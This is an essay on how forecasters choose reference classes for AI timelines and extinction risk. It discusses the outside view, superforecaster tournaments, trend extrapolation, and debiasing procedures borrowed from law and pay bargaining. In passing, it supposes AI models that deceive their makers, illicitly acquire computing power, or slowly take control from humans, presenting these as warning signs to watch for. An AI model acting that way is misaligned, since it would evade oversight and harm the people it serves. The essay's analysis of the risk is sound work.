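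Someone might say that their friends are biased towards early dates for AI, so on the outside view they should move their own date later. Kokotajlo points out that intuition decides both which biases they think of and how far they move the date. It would be clearer to say "I'm deferring to the experts" or "this sounds too weird to me". The vague phrase "outside view" makes a motivated choice harder to detect, because if the speaker used no cases, nobody can ask which ones they left out.

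Two people who later reviewed the post on LessWrong thought Kokotajlo had gone too far. One pointed out that people misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism" all the time, and that this is no reason to drop them. This reviewer had also found that the slogan tended to make conversations worse, and suggested asking people what they mean instead. The other agreed that calling Hanson's growth forecast an outside view made it sound stronger than it was, but still found it useful to separate arguments that look for patterns from arguments that look at mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the first reviewer's milder proposal sensible but stood by his own, and said the question was how each worked in practice. His 20% figure came from memories of hundreds of conversations, so it isn't strong evidence. The milder proposal seems enough, since "which cases?" is a short question.

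People still use "outside view" in the ways he disliked. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander leaves some probability for AI arriving after 2045, partly because of "the Outside View argument", by which he means that some smart people disagree with him. Their disagreement may be a good reason to be less sure, but it involves no past cases.

The same kind of deference can change a number greatly. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) first estimates a 42.22% chance of doom by reasoning from causes. He then gives 60% of the weight to the typical estimate of superforecasters, people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments. Their estimate was 0.88%, which brings his to 17.42%. He admits that the 60% is "largely arbitrary", and a year earlier he had given superforecasters 80%, which would now produce 9.1%.

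Robins also changed his reference class. He had once lowered his estimate because people have so often predicted the end of the world. He now thinks AI belongs with occasions when leading experts said that their own field might cause human extinction, and the only other case he can find is nuclear weapons. That is a reasonable way to exclude cranks, but it leaves only one past case, which humanity has survived so far, and one case can't support either a high or a low estimate.

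### Is it neutral to refuse every class?

*But AI is Different* (2026) accuses people who fear AI of "reference-class escape". It says they answer every precedent by claiming that a sufficiently intelligent system would be different, which no evidence about present systems can refute. A commenter that identified itself as an autonomous AI agent replied that forcing AI into a class is no better supported than taking it out of one. On that view, saying "AI is just like earlier technologies" is as overconfident as saying "AI is like nothing before".

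Even if nobody can predict the effects of AI, that doesn't settle what to do about it. Cowen has argued that nobody can foresee these effects, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, and that society should "take the plunge". Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien ship approaching, nobody could predict what it would do, but it would be odd to conclude that we were safe. Cowen also appealed to past cases, saying that people were right to go ahead with fire. Alexander responded with two reference classes of his own. None of about a hundred major inventions killed humanity, but in about a dozen cases a cleverer human species replaced its predecessor. So an argument that began with a refusal to predict became another dispute over which reference class to use.

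Alexander says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. He makes fun of people who list a hundred things the aliens might do and give each a 1% chance, because the result depends on how they divide up the possibilities. His 50% isn't neutral either, because it depends on the same choice. Someone could instead divide the future into extinction, survival under the control of AI, and survival with humans in control, and give each a third.

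Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, uses a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to show how much this matters. In the model, four safeguards could save humanity. Science might stall before AI becomes extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If neither happens, the AI might have harmless goals, or people might detect and disable any AI with harmful goals. A forecaster who knows nothing gives each safeguard a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones fail.

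| What the forecaster assumes | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| Four safeguards, each with a 50% chance | 6.25% |
| Half the ways of overseeing AI need an AI with harmless goals | 9.4% |
| A third of the ways need such an AI, and another third need a ban | 10.4% |
| The original four, plus four that nobody has thought of | 0.39% |

In the second row, half the methods of oversight are useless by the time people need them, so the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%. The forecaster learns nothing about AI from one row to the next, but the highest figure is about 27 times the lowest. Grossi relates this to the distinction between risk, where we know the odds, and uncertainty, where we don't. Because nobody knows how many safeguards are missing from the list, he sees no sensible basis for a number or even a range. Adding unknown ways for things to go wrong could also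 push the figure back up.

Rules meant to avoid numbers, such as "there is no evidence of danger, so governments shouldn't act" or "there is no evidence of safety, so companies must stop", still imply an estimate of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. A law requiring tests would cost $50 billion and halve the risk, while a ten-year halt to AI development would cost $20 trillion and also halve it. Judged by expected costs, the tests are better than doing nothing if the risk is above 0.1%, and the halt is better than doing nothing if the risk is above 40%. So someone who opposes even the tests is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, and someone who would choose the halt over doing nothing is acting as if it were above 40%. Putting a higher value on human survival lowers both thresholds but doesn't remove them.

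A person could also oppose the tests on principle. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, and many people would agree whatever the risk. That case against restrictions depends on a view about freedom, not on the lack of a reference class. They also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also do good if it is high.

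Arguments for caution can also rest on a hidden estimate, but *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* states its threshold openly, so readers can argue about where it should be. It calls for precautions if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop a technology "that we can't be confident humanity would survive". This threshold is lower than it may seem, because if such a technology had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the overall risk that triggers precautions would be one in 10,000.

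### Does reasoning about causes avoid the problem?

Yudkowsky prefers instead to ask how AI would cause or avoid a catastrophe. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog did this in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He gave a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe, and 70% that better methods do so if ordinary training fails. If both fail, he gave a 60% chance that a near miss leads people to shut the AI down, and 20% that it couldn't defeat us anyway. The chance that everything goes wrong is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

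This chain of estimates is clear and easy to dispute, but its result is sensitive to small changes. Taking 20 points off each of the three middle estimates raises it to 10.8%. The result also depends on which causes are included. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of disaster from people misusing AI at 8%, three times the total for the whole chain, but misuse isn't one of the stages. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that the total risk includes outcomes that need no sudden catastrophe, such as a slow and permanent loss of human control, and that leaving them out amounts to assuming they have no chance of happening.

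Max Harms, an alignment researcher, objects in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026) that almost anything looks improbable if one divides it into enough stages and gives each a moderate probability. He also imagines that humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. Even a generous-sounding 99% chance of surviving each year gives a 63% chance of extinction. Someone who wants a low or high number can therefore get it by choosing whether to divide the disaster or survival into steps. Bentham's Bulldog had expected this objection, and wrote in his review that his stages already allow for the failure of earlier ones and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He's right that the method isn't always a trick. Robins multiplied the chances for eleven claims, more than twice as many stages as Bentham's Bulldog used,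 and still reached 42.22%.

People can agree on the stages and still disagree about what new evidence means. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a new model finds many unknown security flaws in software. Someone who expects AI's abilities to grow faster than our ability to control it will raise their estimate of the risk, while someone who expects scares to bring regulation in time will lower theirs. The post also argues that years without a catastrophe can't show which of them is right, because both expected those years.

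That goes a little too far, since theories about causes also predict things other than catastrophes. They can differ about whether tests will catch models that deceive their makers, and researchers can check. The post's own remedy relies on such predictions. It proposes that the two sides name an early sign of disaster, such as an AI illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing power without human help, and agree beforehand on what it would mean. The main advantage of causal theories over reference classes is that researchers can test parts of a mechanism now, whereas they won't learn much more about AI from past cases such as mammoths.

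A forecast built on causes is also easier to trace when it changes. In 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that companies would rather keep than their human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons included a new version of METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and data from newer models. Critics can examine each change and also question whether task length is the right thing to measure, which is a matter of judgement.

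*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because every probability is a model's prediction and different models naturally give different answers. But a forecaster still has to choose a model. For weather, we can prefer the model whose 30% forecasts come true about 30% of the time. We have no record of AI catastrophes to test models against in this way, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that people dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers that go into them.

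Past cases are still useful inside a causal argument when one of its steps resembles many earlier events. If a forecast depends on how quickly companies can build power stations for their data centres, we can check how long hundreds of finished ones took. Harms's complaint about taking "the outside view on each step" doesn't apply to that step, but it does apply to estimating the chance that a superintelligent AI will be safe after ordinary training, since nobody has ever trained one.

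## How have forecasters who rely on base rates done on AI?

Superforecasters usually begin by looking for a base rate. In 2022 eighty of them made forecasts about AI alongside a group of experts, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. Both groups badly underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters more so than the experts. Nobody can yet score their forecasts of whether AI will wipe out humanity, the question on which the two groups disagreed most.

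### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters or experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own.

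The organisers paid for persuasion as well as accuracy, giving cash prizes to participants whose explanations were most useful to their teammates. They couldn't wait until 2100 to check the most distant forecasts, so for those they rewarded the people who best predicted what other participants would say. This encourages people to understand their opponents, but someone can also win by predicting a shared mistake.

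The table gives the median chance of human extinction by 2100 from three causes, as reported in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the Institute's research director. (Extinction here included any fall in the population to below 5,000.)

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts on that subject |
|---|---|---|
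| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Asteroids and other causes outside human control | 0.004% | About the same |

The two groups agreed about asteroids, for which scientists have millions of years of evidence, but differed seven- or eightfold about nuclear war and AI, which lack a good base rate. If experts were simply worse at handling small probabilities, as Karger had wondered, they should also have given a higher figure than the other group for asteroids.

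Months of debate only slightly narrowed the gap between superforecasters and AI experts on the risk of extinction from AI. Before seeing each other's forecasts, the superforecasters put the risk at 0.5% and the experts put it at 6%. Both figures then fell, and the experts' estimate went from twelve times the superforecasters' to about eight times. Karger was not sure that persuasion caused even this change, since news about AI safety during those months might also have reassured people.

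*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests an explanation much like Kunda's account of motivated reasoning. People may look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon, as with forecasts for 2100. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were. But the difference between near and distant forecasts also has an innocent explanation, since someone who thinks the danger will come from AI much stronger than today's would honestly make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for the end of the century.

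### Which past cases did they cite?

Each team summarized its members' arguments in writing. The later teams mixed professions, so it is easier to tell which cases supported high and low forecasts than which cases each profession preferred.

People who expected slow progress noted that the idea of AI was about 75 years old and that many optimistic forecasts had failed, including some that Ray Kurzweil had made for 2019. They added that earlier AI methods had improved quickly before reaching their limits. People who expected fast progress pointed to the previous few years, when each language model had improved on the last and researchers had reached many milestones ahead of schedule. One team that Hadshar quotes thought the main difference was between "projecting from very recent trends" and "taking the long view".

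The superforecasters presumably gave more weight to the long view, since they expected "advanced AI" later than the AI experts did. Their median date was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts, though only nine experts answered. To qualify as advanced, an AI had to pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with people trying to expose it as an AI.

People who gave low estimates of extinction risk mostly argued that killing everyone would be very hard, because some people live in deserts or on remote islands. One team argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down isolated tribes than people have to exterminate raccoons. Raccoons are a convenient choice, since the comparison is much less reassuring with mammoths, which people hunted and which are now extinct.

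### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probability each group had given to four AI results that did occur.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
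| Its score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, but they too gave each result less than a 50% chance.

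The four misses in the same direction should count for less than four separate mistakes, because much the same improvement in language models produced all four results. A person who underestimated that improvement once was bound to do so again.

The forecasters expected too much of green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Some of their advantage on AI may therefore come from experts' general tendency to expect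 a lot from their own field.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because some questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Their success doesn't show that they would have predicted the AI results, and a one-off event such as winning a gold medal has no obvious trend line.

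### Why did they underestimate AI?

They may have chosen the wrong reference class. Seventy-five years of failed predictions show that people who make bold public claims about AI tend to be too optimistic. That is a good reason to discount such claims, but it is little help in predicting how fast a particular benchmark score will rise. A rule that new technologies disappoint their enthusiasts would have worked well for hydrogen and carbon capture in the same tournament, and nothing in the rule indicates that AI would be an exception.

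A narrower reference class was available, and it supported the opposite conclusion. An earlier group of forecasters had predicted scores on MATH and MMLU, and the results came out in mid-2022, during the tournament. *AI Forecasting* (2023) reports that the scores were far higher than those forecasters had thought likely, and that experts had underestimated them too. At least one team in the tournament mentioned these results. Reichenbach would have preferred this class because it concerned the same benchmarks and the same kind of forecaster. But it covered only one year, which someone could reasonably have called a fluke.

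This also suggests that the forecasters ignored a trend they could have measured. That criticism seems fair, at least for the benchmark scores. Some of them did consider the recent trend but wrongly decided that it couldn't last, out of a sensible worry that nobody can tell from the early part of a curve where it will flatten.

The choice of participants is a weaker explanation. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Karger also suspected that some of the most worried experts didn't join because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks. This selection could affect the gap between the groups on extinction, but it doesn't explain why both underestimated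 AI progress. One would expect experts from a movement that takes AI so seriously to overestimate it.

The tournament's participants mixed base rates with trends, expert opinion and hunches, so their results don't show exactly how a forecast made only from base rates would have done. They also stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The panels of 2025 and 2026

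In 2025 the Institute began asking a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

In April and May 2026 the Institute asked its panel, in effect, to choose a reference class. The question used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, farming at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average chance that AI will have reached each level by 2040:

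| Level | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 8, such as electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, such as farming | 24% | 23% |
| 10, such as the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Superforecasters and experts therefore both gave roughly a one in three chance that AI will matter at least as much as farming did. Nine months earlier, superforecasters had most often picked credit cards as the most likely match for AI's importance, and now they most often picked electricity. They had moved about twice as far up the scale as the experts. They also expected AGI slightly sooner, with a median date of 2047 against the experts' 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

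A good forecaster should change their mind in response to evidence, but a well-calibrated one shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next change. If they could, they could make that change immediately. A single upward revision proves little, but if the panel keeps revising its estimates of AI upwards, its starting point was probably too low.

Larger surveys of AI researchers have shifted too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047, and asks whether they were responding to progress or following the old habit of placing it 15 to 25 years ahead. Habit alone doesn't explain the change, because the expected wait fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 24 years in the 2023 survey. If researchers had kept the same distance, the median would have moved later, to 2068.

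### Trend lines also have to be chosen

If base rates did badly on AI, forecasters could extend recent trends instead, an approach that one recent test favours. ForecastBench compares how accurately AI systems predict events with superforecasters' results from 2024. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* fitted a straight line to the scores and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the Institute's panel later gave median dates of 2028 (superforecasters) and 2030 (experts). The Institute reported in July 2026 that AI had matched the 2024 results, a few months earlier than the straight line projected and years earlier than the panel's medians.

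Some people dispute that result. On questions taken from prediction markets, forecasters see the current market price, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) found that no forecaster, human or machine, reliably beat it. Equal scores on these questions may show only that both humans and machines are good at using the market. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says in *Not So Fast* that it has not found AI to be as good as superforecasters in its client work, though its sample is small. It has an interest in saying so, but anyone can check whether a comparison with results from 2024 is out of date.

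People who agree to extrapolate a trend must still decide what to measure and what shape of curve to fit. Suppose the longest task that AI can do reliably has grown from one hour to two and then to four over two years. Someone who adds two hours a year will expect ten hours after three more years, while someone who keeps doubling will expect 32. Measured progress can also come in jumps. METR's figure for the longest software task that AI completes with 80% success was 1.5 hours when the Institute's spring survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and a new model from Anthropic reached 3.1 before the survey closed.

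The choice of measure matters at least as much. The AI Futures Project originally based its forecasts on METR's task lengths, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also uses revenue and how much AI speeds up people's work. These additions are reasonable, but someone who preferred a later date could just as reasonably extend the growth of the world economy, which AI has hardly changed so far. Forecasters have much the same room for motivated choice among trends as among reference classes, except that a bad choice will show sooner if the trend is in something people measure every month.

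### Does this make the extinction forecasts less credible?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and found almost no correlation. The data therefore don't support the conclusion that people who were wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad are also wrong about extinction.

A later project, reported in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, helps to explain why. It brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Yet the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by then. They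 mostly disagreed about what would happen afterwards, which benchmarks don't measure. Even the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

The estimates are also sensitive to how the question is asked. The Institute asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and their median answer was 2%, between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. When the researchers showed them the known probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, the median fell to one in 30 million. When follow-up work removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. Nobody has tried this on the superforecasters or the experts, who are more used to small probabilities but might be affected too.

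The milestones matter to the extent that superforecasters thought extinction unlikely because they thought powerful AI was far away. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, which the superforecasters had given a 13% chance. Their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Someone who trusts the superforecasters' judgement of the danger, but thinks they were wrong about the speed, should therefore start nearer 1% than 0.225%, which is still well below the experts' 6%.

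## Which safeguards keep the desired answer out of the choice?

Warning people about bias doesn't seem to help much. In Spamann (2020), *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, American law students argued an insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court. The instructor assigned sides at random, usually half an hour or less before the students spoke. Afterwards, more than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. In two of the classes, half the students first read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but the reminder made no detectable difference.

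Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, also report disappointing results from telling bargainers about the bias. The bargainers expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think that they themselves were immune. People can sincerely resolve to be fair and still choose the reference class they want, so a safeguard has to change the procedure for choosing one. Most of the evidence on such procedures comes from lawsuits, pay negotiations and public construction, and nobody has tested them on forecasts about AI.

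### Choosing before taking sides

If people choose a reference class before they know which answer they will want, the wish can't affect the choice. The experiment with the injured Texas motorcyclist tested something close to this. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports that 94% of pairs settled when they learned their sides only after predicting the judge's award, against 72% of pairs who knew their sides from the start.

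The true effect may be smaller. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their sides early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication a success because the result went in the same direction and people who knew their side weighed the legal arguments in its favour. The bias itself looks solid, but it is less clear how much hiding the sides helps in practice.

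Hiding people's roles from them is also difficult outside a laboratory. Babcock and colleagues point out that people in a real road accident know from the beginning who hit whom. Most people who write about AI have likewise taken a side before they look for comparisons, and Spamann's students became biased in less than an hour.

Researchers could instead ask outsiders to choose the reference class. They might give historians short descriptions of past cases, with names and outcomes removed, and ask which most resemble AI. This could work for obscure cases, such as the arrival of a particular weed in New Zealand, but any historian would recognise the atomic bomb. People who have no opinion about AI also often know little about it, so they may choose a poor class even without a motive to.

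### Borrowing a list made for another purpose

In Pennsylvania, teachers' unions and school boards chose different towns for salary comparisons. In Wisconsin, teachers and boards agree to use the schools in the same athletic conference. Nobody drew up the conferences with salaries in mind, so neither side can accuse the other of picking schools for what they pay.

Park (2018), in *Institutionalization of athletic conferences for wage comparison in collective bargaining*, asked whether negotiators compare wages within athletic conferences because these are the best comparison groups. When officials rearranged the conferences for reasons unrelated to pay, negotiators changed their comparison groups to match. New opponents for a school's football team don't change which jobs its teachers compete for, so Park concludes that technical merit is unlikely to explain the change and that the negotiators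 were following a convention.

A convention can still be very useful in a pay dispute, where both sides mainly need a figure they can accept. But a forecast also has to be accurate, and people could all agree on a reference class for AI that gives the wrong answer.

Borrowing an existing list stops a forecaster from picking cases one at a time. For example, in a 2005 history of economic growth, the economist Richard Lipsey and two colleagues listed 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Someone who uses the whole list can't leave out cases that don't suit their argument. But AI could go on many existing lists, including lists of weapons and invasive species, and a forecaster who knows roughly what each one will show can pick the list that gives the answer they want. The reason a list was made also matters. Pessimists Archive gathered old alarms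 about technology long before most people had heard of ChatGPT, but it gathered them because they looked silly afterwards.

### Letting an authority fix the class

Bent Flyvbjerg's method for public projects takes the choice of reference class away from the people who want the project. The planner finds a class of similar finished projects, calculates how far their costs overran, and raises the new estimate accordingly. In 2004 the British Department for Transport published guidance, based on work by Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI, that already contained the classes and their overruns. A planner only had to look up the type of project and decide how much risk of an overrun was acceptable.

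The first project to use reference class forecasting was a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected it to cost £320 million, including £64 million for unexpected costs, which added 25% to the basic estimate. Based on the record of earlier rail projects, they needed to add 40%, for a budget of £357 million, to have an even chance of staying within it. For an 80% chance, they needed to add 57%, for a budget of £400 million.

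The line opened three years late, in 2014, and cost £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices. The city had changed its plans in the meantime, so this cost is only roughly comparable with the estimate. The method had raised the estimate, but not nearly enough. The consultants who applied it had warned that this could happen, because the tram was at an earlier stage than the projects in the class had been when their budgets were set. An 80% forecast should fail one time in five, so one bad result can't refute it, but the warning shows that someone still has to judge whether even an official class fits.

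Critics have also attacked the figures behind the method. Construction researcher Peter Love and several colleagues argue that the size of an overrun depends heavily on which early estimate counts as the budget, and that much of the overrun comes from later changes to what the client wants built. If they are right, the official reference class partly measures how often clients change their plans.

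An official list of classes also gives people a reason to argue about labels. For an 80% chance of staying within budget, the 2004 guidance added 57% to cost estimates for rail projects but only 32% to those for roads. Someone planning a guided busway, which is a bit like both, would have had an incentive to call it a road.

No authority could do the same for AI as a whole, because it would have no record of finished cases from which to calculate an adjustment. Governments also have their own interests, such as economic growth and the next election. The method could help with parts of the question, for instance how late and how far over budget large data centres are likely to be.

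### Letting the statistics decide

Edward Cheng, a law professor, proposed in the Columbia Law Review that courts should use data to choose between reference classes. One of his examples is Charles Shonubi, who flew to New York with balloons of heroin in his stomach. His sentence depended on how much he had smuggled over eight trips, but officials had weighed only the last load. Prosecutors estimated the rest from the loads of 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but nobody suggested using toll collectors as the reference class.

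Cheng's answer is that every reference class amounts to a simple statistical model, and statisticians already have ways to choose between models. A common one is the Akaike information criterion:

score = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of rates the model has to estimate and L is the probability it gives to the observed data. A lower score is better, so a model that splits the cases more finely has to fit noticeably better to be preferred. Cheng adds that a court only has to compare the classes that the two sides propose, rather than search through every possible class.

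We can try this on Lena, the accounting student from the first section, using her college's records:

| Model | Rates to estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for all students | 1 | 1,348 |
| Separate rates with and without a degree | 2 | 1,326 |
| Separate rates with and without a full-time job | 2 | 1,286 |

The job model scores much better, so Lena's chance of finishing is 35%. But it scores better largely because 200 students had jobs and only 50 had degrees. The finishing rate for students with degrees was further from the average than the rate for students with jobs. The score measures which fact is more useful for predicting students in general, which isn't quite what Lena's friends were arguing about.

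The method fails for AI because there are too few cases. Hanson's two models of economic history fit the record almost equally well, yet they can give very different forecasts for the next jump. The problem is worse for human extinction, because no recorded case ended in it. A model with a single extinction rate of zero fits perfectly, so splitting the cases can only add to the penalty. The widest class on offer, such as all inventions, would therefore always score best, and it is also the most reassuring.

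### Finding fault with one's own class

Babcock and colleagues had more success when they asked people to criticise their own case. They gave the motorcycle dispute to 49 pairs of business students. In 23 pairs, both students read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then had to list the weaknesses in theirs before bargaining.

| | Did not list weaknesses | Listed weaknesses |
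|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |

These are large effects from an exercise that takes little effort, but the first row compares nine failures with one. The writer Garth Sundem, who interviewed George Loewenstein for a book, wrote more modestly in Scientific American that listing the holes in one's own case "helped a bit", and that asking people to write an essay from the other side's point of view had not worked. That may be because people can write such an essay without asking whether their own prediction is too high, though this is only a guess.

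Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, tried the same exercise on 468 law students from twelve schools. Listing weaknesses reduced bias in the students' predictions of the court's decision, but not in their views of a fair settlement. The paper also cites a study of practising lawyers in which the exercise did not improve predictions about real cases. That study's researchers suspected that people with more invested in a case are harder to talk out of their views.

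This is discouraging for AI, because people who have spent years on the subject are invested in it too. Deciding which cases are comparable is also more like judging fairness than predicting a court's award, since nobody will announce the right answer. Tying the exercise to the forecast might help. Someone who compares AI with electricity could write down what would make that comparison misleading, and roughly how much too high or too low the forecast would then be. They might still list only trivial weaknesses, so it would be sensible to show the list to an opponent.

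### Publishing the choice

People might choose their comparisons more carefully if they had to reveal them. The American rule that made companies name the peers they used to set executive pay was a test of this. The government announced the final rule in August 2006, after most companies had chosen that year's peers, so the 2006 lists show how companies chose before they knew that outsiders would see the lists.

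Faulkender and Yang (2012), in *Is Disclosure an Effective Cleansing Mechanism?*, followed 763 companies from 2006 to 2009 and found that the preference for highly paid peers grew stronger. The typical pay of chief executives in the companies' peer groups rose by about $503,000, partly because companies added peers that paid well and dropped peers that paid less. Over the same period, average pay among the 900 companies that could have served as peers fell by $459,000. Even companies whose shareholders had complained about pay did not improve.

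The rule applied to all companies at once and a financial crisis followed, so we can't be sure that disclosure caused the increase in bias, but it clearly didn't stop the bias. Faulkender and Yang suggest that disclosure let companies see how others chose their peers and copy their methods. They also found that the bias did not grow at companies with large institutional investors or with boards that monitored closely, so disclosure may work only where someone is able and willing to object.

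People arguing about AI already disclose the comparisons they use, because their arguments depend on them. They rarely disclose the comparisons they considered and rejected, and the American rule didn't require companies to do so either.

### Reporting every defensible class

A stricter kind of disclosure is to calculate the answer for every reference class a reasonable person might use and publish all the results. Psychologists do the same with the many small decisions in data analysis, and call it a multiverse analysis. Those decisions can change the conclusion. In a project led by Raphael Silberzahn, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

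In his work on AI, Zach Freitas-Groff published all his base rates for extinction, including the ones he distrusted. Readers can therefore see that the answer depends on the reference class, and can change the weights. To be useful to others, such a report should also include a rule for each class that someone else could apply to get the same list of cases. For example, a class could be defined as "technologies that at least ten governments have restricted because they could kill many people" rather than "dangerous technologies".

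An author can still cheat by adding near-duplicates. Suppose one class gives a 10% risk and another gives 1%, for an average of 5.5%. If the author replaces the second class with three slightly different versions of it, all giving 1%, the average falls to 3.25% without any new evidence. To prevent this, the author can group related classes into families, give each family a weight, and divide that weight among its members. Someone still has to decide which classes are related, but readers can see that decision.

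The author also decides what counts as "defensible". If the standard is too loose, the list will include classes like consumer products, and the range will be too wide to use. If it is too strict, the list can leave out the class an opponent would have chosen.

### Letting opponents nominate classes

The obvious way to fill such gaps is to ask the opponents to nominate reference classes, but combining their nominations is difficult. If a neutral person averages the two sides' figures, each side gains by exaggerating. For example, if the nominated classes give 1% and 9%, the average is 5%, but the worried side can raise it to 15% by finding a class that gives 29%.

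Some employers and unions discourage self-serving proposals by using final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator has to accept one side's proposal unchanged. A side that exaggerates will probably lose, so both have a reason to make proposals a neutral person would find sensible. *The Role of Judicial Discretion in Dispute Settlement* (Andreoni and Madoff, 2007) reports that people settle more often under this system than when the arbitrator can choose any figure, both in laboratory experiments and in real disputes. It adds that the system can fail when the bargainers are extremely optimistic, presumably because each side then expects the arbitrator to prefer its proposal even if it is extreme.

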